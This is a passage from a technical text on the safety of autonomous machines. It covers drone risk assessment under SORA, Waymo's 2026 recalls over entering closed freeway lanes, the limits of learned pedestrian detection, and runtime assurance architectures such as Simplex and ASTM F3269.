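In step 3, the company can lower the class by showing that fewer people are at risk. Each point off the class corresponds to a reduction of roughly 90%. The company could claim one or two points because most people are under roofs that the drone cannot penetrate, and one or two for flying when few people are around. It could claim one for using observers to watch the ground, and one or two for softening the impact, typically with a parachute.

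A measure earns points based on its robustness, which is the lower of two ratings, one for how much it reduces the risk and one for how good the evidence for this is. A parachute needs at least medium robustness to earn a point, so an excellent parachute with poor evidence earns no points. If the company gets one point for roofs and one for the parachute, its final class is 4.

A rough calculation shows the effect of those two points. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the band, there is one person for every 200 m². If a crashing drone sweeps 40 m² (an illustrative figure) and kills everyone in that area, it would kill 0.2 people on average. The roofs and the parachute each cut this by 90%, together to 0.002. The company could then lose control of the drone once in 2,000 hours without exceeding the target, compared with once in 200,000 hours without them.

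#### Risk of hitting another aircraft

Step 4 sorts the airspace into air risk classes from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft there. The class depends on the altitude, whether the airspace is controlled, whether an airport is nearby, and whether the ground below is urban or rural. Low flights over a town in uncontrolled airspace are normally in class c.

Operators may lower this class in step 5, for instance by flying only at certain times. The parcel company posts observers along the route, so that one of them can always see the drone, scan the sky and talk to the pilot. This lowers the class from c to b.

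Step 6 sets requirements for avoiding the aircraft that remain. Without observers, a flight in class c would need a detect-and-avoid system of medium robustness. EASA accepts observers as an alternative in every class. It assumes they cannot detect an aircraft more than about 3.7 km away, and wants their warning to reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. A light aircraft at 60 m/s covers that distance in about 62 seconds, so the pilot would have at least 47 seconds to get the drone out of the way.

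#### From risk classes to requirements

Step 7 combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI:

| Air risk class | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
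| Class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Flights with a final ground risk class above 7 belong in the certified category. The parcel flight has ground risk class 4 and air risk class b, so it is at SAIL III. Removing the parachute, the observers, or both would raise it to SAIL IV.

The difference between SAIL III and SAIL IV matters a great deal to a small company. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, the designer needs a type certificate, as makers of crewed aircraft do.

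Step 8 deals with a drone that flies away. The company works out how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 km, and calculates the average population density within that distance. It uses the average here because the drone might go in any direction. At SAIL III, the lowest of three levels of containment is enough if the average stays below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km. If 50,000 people come to an open-air concert next to the route, the drone needs medium containment or cannot fly that evening.

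In step 9, the company looks up the robustness it needs for each of 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. At SAIL III, one objective (operational procedures) requires high robustness, nine require medium and six require low, and the company need not show compliance with the remaining one. At SAIL IV, four require high robustness and the other 13 require medium. One objective is to define measurable environmental conditions for safe flight. In step 10, the company collects all the evidence in a portfolio, and the authority bases its decision on that portfolio.

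### Flights that the authority has already assessed

Many operators don't go through the ten steps because an authority has already completed them for common kinds of flight. Under a predefined risk assessment, the operator still applies for an authorisation but can rely on EASA's assessment. Under a standard scenario, the operator only declares that it will meet the conditions and uses a drone with the right class label.

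An appendix to the EU regulation contains the standard scenarios. The conditions of the first, STS-01, include the following:

- The pilot keeps the drone in sight at all times.
- The drone has a class C5 label and stays within 120 m of the ground.
- It flies at less than 5 m/s unless it is on a tether.
- It flies over a controlled ground area, where only people involved in the operation are present. This area includes a contingency area at least 10 m wide and a ground risk buffer whose width depends on the drone's height and weight.

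These conditions keep uninvolved people away from a drone, as a fence keeps them away from a robot. A surveying firm can tape off a city building site and fly slowly over it without using a population map, because the only people below work for the firm or have agreed to take part. The parcel drone cannot use STS-01 because the company cannot keep residents out of a suburb.

The operator has to ensure that the scenario's conditions hold throughout the flight. EASA makes the operator fully responsible for ensuring that nobody else is in the controlled area. If a jogger enters the area, the flight is no longer within the scenario, even though the drone is still inside its geofence and all its instruments show normal values.

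### Weaknesses in the population data and assumptions

The ground risk class depends heavily on a population map, which is often based on a census that counts people where they live. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) acknowledges that census maps typically show commercial, recreational and industrial areas as unpopulated, even though these can be crowded at certain times of day.

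For flights at heights up to about 150 m, EASA suggests population maps with squares of 200 by 200 m. At 4,000 people per square kilometre, one square has 160 residents. If it also contains a school with 600 pupils, the density on a weekday morning is at least 15,000 people per square kilometre. This would raise the parcel flight from ground class 4 to 5 and from SAIL III to IV. The same drone on the same route would then need a design verification report from EASA to fly during lessons.

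To deal with this, authorities may give such areas a high but credible density on the map. Operators can then estimate how many people are there when they fly, and may claim more than the usual two points if the number is much lower. EASA used this approach for the maps it provides. The correction is sensible, but operators do the counting and benefit from a low count. Because a claim of this size needs high robustness, the authority or a third party must verify the evidence, which should discourage operators from choosing an unusually quiet time to count.

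EASA warns that local circumstances such as special events could also invalidate the assumptions about other aircraft, and wants operators to have a way of learning about changes in the local airspace. The method leaves out collisions between two drones, which EASA intends to cover in a later version. If several companies deliver parcels over the same suburb, such collisions may become one of the more common types of accident.

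The SAIL is also less closely tied to the safety target than the calculation above implies. EASA says the levels reflect a maximum rate at which operators may lose control, but adds that the SAIL "is not quantitative" and corresponds to a set of activities and evidence. Redmill's objection to integrity levels applies here too, because an operator can complete every activity for SAIL III without anyone having measured how often its drones get out of control.

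The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) makes its assumptions unusually easy to check. An authority that doubts the population map can substitute its own density figure and look up the new ground risk class in a minute. Waymo's approved operational design domain can't be checked this way because it allows or excludes conditions without stating how much risk each one adds.

### Waymo's taxis in closed freeway lanes

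Waymo's vehicles exposed a different weakness in 2026, when they repeatedly entered places on an approved road that road crews had closed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones:

| Date | Place | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
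| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones into a closed lane |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures. It restricted freeway driving again the day after the May entries. In June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every affected vehicle had the update.

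The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three taxis entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November, but Rivers's account suggests the 9th.

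Shortly afterwards, police cars on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic when a Waymo taxi tried to pass them. According to Rivers, the taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the California halt was the second in the state that year.

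On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy at the end of November, so the vehicles stay off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

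The closed-lane events caused no reported collisions or injuries, and Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The June update did not solve the problem, and it is hard to tell how much it helped. There were 13 entries in about five weeks before the update and 11 incidents in less than six weeks in the autumn, but comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

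The approved ODD includes freeways but does not mention construction zones, so it is unclear whether the taxis had left it. They should have stayed out of the closed lane in either case, by handling the closure if it was within the ODD or by recognising the boundary if it was not. Arguing about the definition would therefore not have protected the road workers.

### Recognising a boundary that no map contains

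Some of these boundaries could have been mapped, since Waymo describes the Phoenix construction zones as planned in advance. A company that receives a list of planned closures every evening can add them to its geofence, which will be accurate if the crew starts on time and puts the cones where the plan shows them. A rolling roadblock can't be mapped in advance because its position changes from second to second, so the vehicle has to recognise it from its sensor data.

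The system must also respond correctly to the conditions it recognizes. Waymo attributes the May entries partly to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a taxi may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar failure in April, when an empty taxi on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A better detector would not have helped, because the software responded wrongly to water it had already detected.

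Making the software more cautious can create new risks. Suppose a fleet makes a million freeway trips, and one trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane. If the software avoids 99% of closed lanes, ten vehicles still enter one. If it also misclassifies an open lane as closed on one trip in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and some of those vehicles will brake or change lanes abruptly in fast traffic. These false alarms could plausibly hurt more people than the ten entries.

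Waymo and the DMV both used boundaries that a map contains. After the flood, Waymo excluded areas and weather with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and had these limits in place the same day. After the November incidents, the DMV excluded freeways. A map shows very reliably where the freeways are, so the vehicles can follow this limit even though they could not reliably follow a row of cones. But the limit also keeps them off many kilometres of freeway where nobody is working.

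EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD) and to respond when a condition no longer holds. To check this for a limit on rain or fog, testers can put a measuring instrument beside the road and compare its readings with the vehicle's estimate. For a geofence, they can drive the vehicle towards the edge at different speeds and give it a false position.

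Closures are harder to test because crews set them up in so many ways. Testers can stage them on a test track and count how many the vehicle misses. If it misses none of 300, testers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1% of similar ones. But 300 runs past the same row of cones would show little more than a single run. The staged closures need to include missing cones, knocked-over signs, wet reflective tape and a worker waving a torch, each appearing about as often as it does on real roads.

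Drives with a trained driver on board provide more realistic evidence, since every closure where the driver has to take over counts as a miss. Developers can also replay recordings of real entries with new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. This shows whether the update fixes the recorded cases, but Waymo's taxis still entered closed lanes in October after an update meant to prevent this. Waymo's recall report describes the changes but gives no test results, so outsiders could judge the update only by what happened on the road.

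Low speed makes an unmapped boundary much less dangerous. A car at 65 mph that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 140 m to stop, so it must recognise a closure well before the first cone. The cart needs only 1.35 m, so if it fails to recognise the sign at the start of the gas company's roadworks, it can still stop at the barrier around the hole. This works only if the scanner detects the barrier, and a beam at shin height would pass well under plastic tape at waist height.

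## Detecting people and obstacles with learned perception

A safety laser scanner stops the cart for anything in its protective zone that reflects enough of its beam, so it does not have to recognise people. Engineers can test this with a dark cylinder as thin as a leg. In the hall, the object is usually a picker, another cart or a misplaced pallet, and the cart should stop for all of them. Outdoors, the cart may stop for rain, dust, tall grass or the ground. To avoid these false stops, designers use learned perception, in which a model trained on data distinguishes a person from a bush. It is much harder to show that such a model detects everyone it must, or that two sensors that rely on such models fail independently.

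### Safety scanners in rain, on slopes and in dust

Makers of safety scanners long had no easy way to demonstrate that their devices worked in bad weather, according to PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications*. The IEC, the body behind IEC 61508, then wrote IEC TS 62998, a specification for safety-related sensors. HSM's *Laser scanner for outdoor use* explains that it defines environmental influences and tests for outdoor use. The first scanner to pass was the outdoorScan3 from the German sensor maker SICK. SICK's *How the outdoorScan3 handles rain* gives its limits in rain, and *First outdoor safety laser scanner certified to IEC TS 62998* gives the one for fog:

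| Weather | Response of the scanner |
|---|---|
| Rain below 10 mm an hour | Works reliably |
| Rain of 10 to 30 mm an hour | Works with suitable weather protection, but occasionally registers the rain as an object and stops the machine |
| Rain above 30 mm an hour | Switches to a safe off state until the rain stops |
| Fog with visibility below 50 m | Switches off its safety outputs, which stops the machine |

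The cart's limit of 2 mm of rain an hour is well within this range. The scanner's reliability is more of a problem, because the cart's protective stop needs performance level e on the street. The scanner's class under IEC TS 62998 corresponds to level d, according to Controls Drives Automation's *certifiable sensor safety outdoors*.

Slopes cause false stops even in good weather. The scanners on one MiR warehouse robot sit 200 mm above the ground, according to the manufacturer's page *Obstacle detection*. At that height, a level beam hits an 8% ramp 2.5 m beyond its foot. With a protective zone of 3.6 m, the cart would stop 1.1 m before the ramp. If it approached at 0.5 m/s, it would need a zone of only about 1.5 m and could drive on. Slowing down helps less with grass hanging over the path, because the grass may be right in front of the cart.

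Dust is worse still on building sites. In experiments in *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a vehicle stirred up a dense cloud in front of a lidar. The cloud dominated the lidar's data when it kept only the strongest echo in each direction. However, echoes from dust are weak, and those from traffic cones and a mannequin behind the cloud stayed strong. The researchers therefore propose a filter that discards weak echoes above the ground before the software looks for objects. This should prevent many false detections, but designers would have to check that a worker in dark, dusty overalls reflects strongly enough to pass the filter.

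Radar is another option, and dust affects it much less. SICK's *From dust to trust* reports that a field robot from the Danish company Agrointelli had fewer false stops after switching to radar, but this is a supplier's account and gives no count. With radar, the cart still cannot distinguish a shrub from a crouching child.

### Why integrity levels do not transfer

The failure-rate bands behind integrity levels measure random hardware faults per hour, whereas a trained model fails on particular inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same response. If the cart's model misses a woman in a grey coat in front of a grey wall, it will probably miss her again tomorrow. A backup computer running the same model would protect well against a broken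 chip, but it would miss her too.

Safety engineers call this a systematic failure because it has a definite cause, which only a change to the design or the process behind it can remove. Ordinary software also fails systematically, and developers deal with this by writing a specification, reviewing the code against it and testing each requirement. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the most detailed account of how far this approach works for artificial intelligence. It notes that data drive the development of AI functions more than specifications do. Designers train a model to detect people because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a person. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*,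 add that engineers have no adequate means of analysing what the model has learned.

Detectors also miss some people more often than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several pedestrian detectors missed people more often when any joint was hidden, when their legs were together, or when they stood side-on to the camera. Someone waiting at the kerb to cross the road is likely to stand with their legs together, side-on to a cart coming along the pavement.

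Pai defines a model's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong, so the result depends on the street as well as the model. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on KITTI, a set of images from German roads, and tested it on 350 images from Lagos. Its average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms, fell from 0.88 to 0.45. A detector trained on a different dataset, CityPersons, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images. The Lagos images also differed in camera and labelling, so the streets may not explain the whole drop. A hardware failure rate can also change with the surroundings, but moving a component such as a relay to another city does not normally reduce its performance this much.

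### From a miss rate to a failure rate

The detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues used missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones in KITTI's test images. On the street, the cart's protective stop may have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. To compare these figures, the designers need to know how often the cart depends on the detector and how many chances the detector gets.

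Suppose ten people an hour step into the cart's path, all fully visible, and the camera takes ten images a second. The cart fails to stop in time if the detector misses a person in every image taken early enough to brake.

| Assumption | Failures to stop per hour |
|---|---|
| The detector gets one image of each person | 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 |
| It gets six images, and misses are independent | 10 × 0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
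| It gets six images, but misses one person in 1,000 in all of them | About 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 |

The same 3% can thus be well within the required limit or three million times above it. If the detector misses some people however many images it gets, they must make up no more than one in 100 million of those who step in front of the cart. Such a person might be wearing a carnival costume or carrying a mattress.

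The conversion depends on further assumptions:

- The people on the street must resemble those in the test images. If they are largely hidden, the detector needs 15 independent images, or 1.5 s, and a child who runs out from behind a van may not be in view for that long.
- A miss in the test must mean a miss on the street. The test counts a detection only if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least half, but the cart might also stop for a badly placed box.
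- A failure to stop must be comparable with a hardware fault. Here it roughly is, because at ten demands an hour a dead scanner would usually fail to protect someone within minutes.
- The detector must keep the same sensitivity. Designers can lower the miss rate by accepting weaker evidence of a person, but the cart will then brake more often for nobody.

Benchmarks for pedestrian detectors usually average the miss rate over settings that allow between 0.01 and one false detection per image. Even the strictest setting allows one false detection per 100 images, which for the cart means one every ten seconds. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) list average miss rates for detectors from 2018 to 2022 of about 9% to 11% on the standard selection of pedestrians and 33% to 53% on heavily hidden ones. They also found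 that the standard selection can leave out a pedestrian standing right in front of the car. They propose counting clearly visible people within 22 m separately, since a car at 30 km/h may need that distance to stop.

Pai applies the same kind of conversion to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system must not miss a sign in more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of 12 images. If misses are independent, a model that misses the sign in 10% of images fails to confirm it about 0.5 times in 10,000, well below the limit of 2.

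Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement as long as engineers verify the system on real sequences. This verification is essential because a model that detected 90% of signs in every image and the other 10% in none would also have a miss rate of 10% per image, but would fail 500 times as often as the target allows.

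Runs of misses matter on roads as well. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its software loses track of the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 3%, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 5 × 10⁻²². That figure is not credible, because low sun could easily cause 14 misses in a second or two.

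### Testing whether sensors miss the same people

A second sensor of a different type can detect some of the people the camera misses. How much it helps depends on how often both sensors miss the same person. The earlier fog calculation shows that an estimate of this based on each sensor's separate failure rate can be badly wrong, so the designers need to count joint misses directly.

The designers could drive the cart past 10,000 people while recording with both a camera and a radar. Suppose the camera misses 300 people and the radar misses 500. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same person about 15 times. If this actually happens 90 times, the designers should use 90 in 10,000 as the joint miss rate and look for a common cause, such as people standing close to a metal fence. They should also count separately for darkness, rain and crowds, because the joint rate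 can be low on average but high in one condition.

The count also needs a list of everyone who was there. Labellers who work from the camera images and lidar data may overlook people the sensors registered poorly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives a mild example from the KITTI dataset, where a detection counted as false may have been a real object that nobody had labelled. An independent record, such as positions from transmitters carried by volunteers, would avoid this problem but cover far fewer people.

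Two programs that use the same camera provide much less protection than two sensors. Onyenweaku and colleagues added a depth map, estimated from the camera image, to a detector's input, and the detector became less accurate. Mud on the lens would have affected both the image and the depth map even if accuracy had improved.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each new image with the training data, often by using the patterns the image produces inside the model. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the cart slows down. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms.

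Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, the cart takes 36,000 images an hour. If one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that makes 36 unfamiliar images, and the monitor catches 34 of them and raises about 1,800 false alarms. The designers could require five alarms in a row, but the cart travels 0.75 m in that half second at top speed.

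Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a related monitor that detects partly hidden pedestrians instead of unfamiliar images. It compares two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. The first is based on the height of the box around the person, which stays roughly the same if a parked car hides the legs. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, which may be the car. If the second estimate is clearly shorter, something is probably in front of the person.

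Given one heavily hidden and one visible pedestrian, the monitor ranks them correctly about 91% of the time, but the cart needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The second distance was greater than the first for 44% of visible pedestrians and 3% of heavily hidden ones. Raising an alarm whenever the second distance is not greater would therefore catch 97% of the heavily hidden pedestrians, but it would also raise a false alarm for 56% of the visible ones. A stricter threshold would reduce both figures. The monitor needs a box from the detector, so it cannot help with the 27% of largely hidden pedestrians whom the detector misses.

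Monitors for unfamiliar inputs have a similar gap. A familiar-looking image, such as the grey coat in front of the grey wall, can still lead to an error. Developers can also test a monitor only on the unfamiliar images they thought to collect. A monitor that catches 95% of their pictures of snow and fog may still miss a carnival costume.

### Wider distances for uncertain detections

Some models output an uncertainty with each detection. The uncertainty is calibrated if it matches the actual errors, so that about 90% of detections with a stated confidence of 90% are correct. The cart can use calibrated uncertainty to set the allowance for sensor error in the separation formula for robots, and so adjust the distance it keeps.

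For example, the camera might locate a person to within 0.3 m in daylight and 1.5 m at dusk, with the same confidence. At 1.5 m/s, the cart needs 3.6 m of clear path before allowing for this error, so it would need 3.9 m in daylight and 5.1 m at dusk. If it has only 3.9 m at dusk, it can slow to just under 1 m/s. A fixed limit would have to allow for the 1.5 m error all day.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* describes a different use, in which a car rejects any lidar detection above an uncertainty threshold before it reaches the software that plans the car's path. This prevents braking for objects that do not exist, but a wrong rejection can hide a real pedestrian from that software. For a slow cart, treating an uncertain object as a person is much safer. The paper also warns that a good score for separating correct from wrong detections does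 not show that a given threshold meets a safety limit. Developers have to show this separately for each condition, such as rain or darkness, with enough independent recordings.

Wider distances cannot protect someone the model does not detect at all. Calibration may also fail in unfamiliar surroundings, where the cart depends on it most.

### A simple channel beneath the learned one

Because of these gaps, Schneider and colleagues expect designers to avoid relying on the learned component for safety. A simple, conventional channel serves as the last layer of defence, and ideally the layers around it work well enough that it never has to act.

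On the cart, the camera model could recognise a pedestrian 10 m ahead and slow the cart early. The safety scanner would still stop the cart for anything in its zone, whatever the model's output. If the model misses the pedestrian, the scanner has to detect them and stop the cart, as it had to in the hall. The model can also reduce false stops by steering the cart around a bush before the bush enters the zone.

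This works only while the model cannot override the scanner. An operator whose cart keeps stopping for overhanging grass will eventually want the model to cancel the stop when it classifies the object as grass. If the designers allow this, the scanner no longer protects a person whom the model misclassifies as grass, and the model becomes part of the safety function. Cutting the grass or accepting the stops would be better.

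### AMLAS and the standards

The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) method helps developers build the safety argument for a trained component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues designed their guidance for the whole machine so that developers use AMLAS for the trained components.

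For the cart, the developers would first state what the camera model must do for the rest of the machine. They would turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting every type of pedestrian on their list at 5 m and in all permitted light. The data would then have to include enough wheelchair users and people seen side-on, with accurate labels. After training, people outside the development team would test the model on images the developers have not used. The last stage would be to test the model in the cart itself, where vibration or a different lens may change the images.

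AMLAS makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, but provides no test that can demonstrate a joint miss rate of one in 100 million. *REDA*, a 2022 proposal for testing person detection in changing weather, cites a literature review that found no adequate methods for proving perception systems reliable.

TR 5469 sorts uses of artificial intelligence by their influence on safety. Applied to the cart, its levels would look like this:

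| Usage level | Role of the model | Example on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety-related system | The camera model triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Is part of such a system but makes no decisions | A model diagnoses dirt on the scanner window |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A model selects scenes for testing |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The camera model slows the cart early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
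| D | Is separate and has no effect on the safety function | A model plans the order of deliveries |

The report also sorts technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. They are not sufficient for class II, but developers can close the gap with additional methods. For class III, no known methods can reduce the risk enough, except at level D, where the model has no effect on safety. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. The classification is useful, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a particular pedestrian detector belongs in class II or III, which is the hardest decision.

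TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

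In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for carmakers. It covers the case where a model meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs. This applies to pedestrian detection, where developers may be able to support a safety claim for clear daylight long before they can support one for snow at night.

IEC TS 62998 focuses on the sensor. A companion report (IEC, 2020) covers the performance class of several sensors after fusion, and a later part (IEC, 2023) covers sensors that provide confidence information with their output. A designer could use this confidence information to increase the cart's distances at dusk.

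### May a trained model carry a safety function?

Some functional safety standards explicitly forbid artificial intelligence in safety functions, according to TR 5469. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* defends this position. Its author, Michael Bearman, is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes mobile robots for warehouses. He accepts learned navigation but wants an independent layer with defined, verifiable logic to stop the robot. His best argument is that nobody fully understands how a learned safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. The cart stops if a scanner loses power, but a camera model that misses a person gives the same output as it would for an empty pavement, so nothing triggers a stop.

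Conventional safety systems have gaps too. Bearman himself describes a 2018 accident in which a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot worked as designed, but its safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying. He concludes that companies need to assess each site before they install a robot. This is sensible, but verifiable logic then protects only against the hazards that the assessment identifies.

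The case for learned safety functions is strongest on the road. The Tempe car needed about 42 m to stop, and even the outdoorScan3's warning field, which is not safety-rated, reaches only 40 m. A car also cannot brake hard for every unidentified object at that distance without endangering the traffic behind it. It has to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag early, and conventional software is very poor at this. Schneider and colleagues also consider AI-based perception often necessary for judging risks in the surroundings. If standards forbid it, fast vehicles must either go without a safety function for pedestrians or rely on a human driver to provide one.

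Both sides can accept a model that only adds protection, but they disagree about whether designers may rely on it to justify a higher speed or a weaker barrier elsewhere. The delivery cart's designers have little reason to, since a scanner and a low speed can protect most people without the model. A robotaxi at 20 m/s depends on its model whether or not anyone calls the model a safety function, so it seems better to treat it as one and demand evidence for it. The EU will require third-party assessment of safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but an assessor will find it as hard as the developer does to show that the model almost never misses the same person in every image.

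## Checking and limiting actions while the system runs

The cart on the street works out a new path several times a second, whereas a robot arm repeats a program that has already been checked. If a trained model chooses the cart's path, designers cannot list in advance every command the model might issue. They can still add a runtime barrier, a component that checks each command before it reaches the motors and overrides the unsafe ones.

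### A complex controller with a simple backup

Many runtime barriers use the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it so that they could test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software during operation. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified;
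- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

On the cart, the planner drives until the monitor predicts a breach of a safety condition, and then the backup takes over and brakes. The backup does not have to find the customer's door or steer around a pram. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but controls the machine only while the monitor permits it.

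Runtime assurance is the broader term, which also covers barriers that adjust a command instead of switching to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) identifies easier verification as its main advantage. Engineers verify only the barrier, so the work does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and they need not repeat it when someone updates that controller. They still need some confidence in the main controller, because a cart with a poor planner would spend much of its time braking.

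In the best-known example, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

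Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses navigation data, aircraft performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision, and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant. The company reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps as of a slightly earlier date. Because these are real rescues, they are stronger evidence than any simulation. However, the system avoids fixed terrain that is already mapped, while the cart's monitor has to allow for people who move.

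### When the monitor must switch

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. If the cart is 1 m from a wall and travelling at 1.5 m/s, it has not hit anything yet, but it needs 1.35 m to stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, which break no safety limit at present, from safe states, in which the system can also stay within its limits from then on. For the cart and a stationary obstacle, a state is safe if

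0.4 × v + v² / (2 × 1.5) < d

where v is the cart's speed in m/s and d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The monitor must switch before this condition fails, with some margin for measurement errors and for the time between two checks.

Engineers can calculate and store the safe states before the system runs, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. The simulation has to end in a state known to be safe, such as standstill for the cart or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues find simulation easier for complex machines and changing surroundings, but its errors grow with the length of the forecast. The cart needs a forecast of only 1.4 s, because it can stop from top speed in that time.

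Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If this happens as soon as the condition holds again, the cart may repeatedly brake and creep forward, which engineers call chattering. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until there is, say, an extra metre of free space. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the rule for returning control afresh for each use.

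### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities normally want evidence that developers wrote each piece of software as rigorously as its potential for harm requires. Developers of a trained autopilot can hardly provide this evidence. The standards body ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, and its examples include ground-collision avoidance and a learned autopilot.

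Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group that revised the standard, explain its terms in *ASTM F3269*. The "complex function" is the unverified controller, and the "recovery function" is the backup. Besides a monitor and a switch, the standard includes an input manager, which checks data for consistency so that a faulty sensor cannot easily mislead the monitor.

Two of its requirements would affect the cart's designers most. First, the barrier must have the assurance level that the task requires of the complex function. If steering past pedestrians requires the highest level, the monitor, switch and backup all need it.

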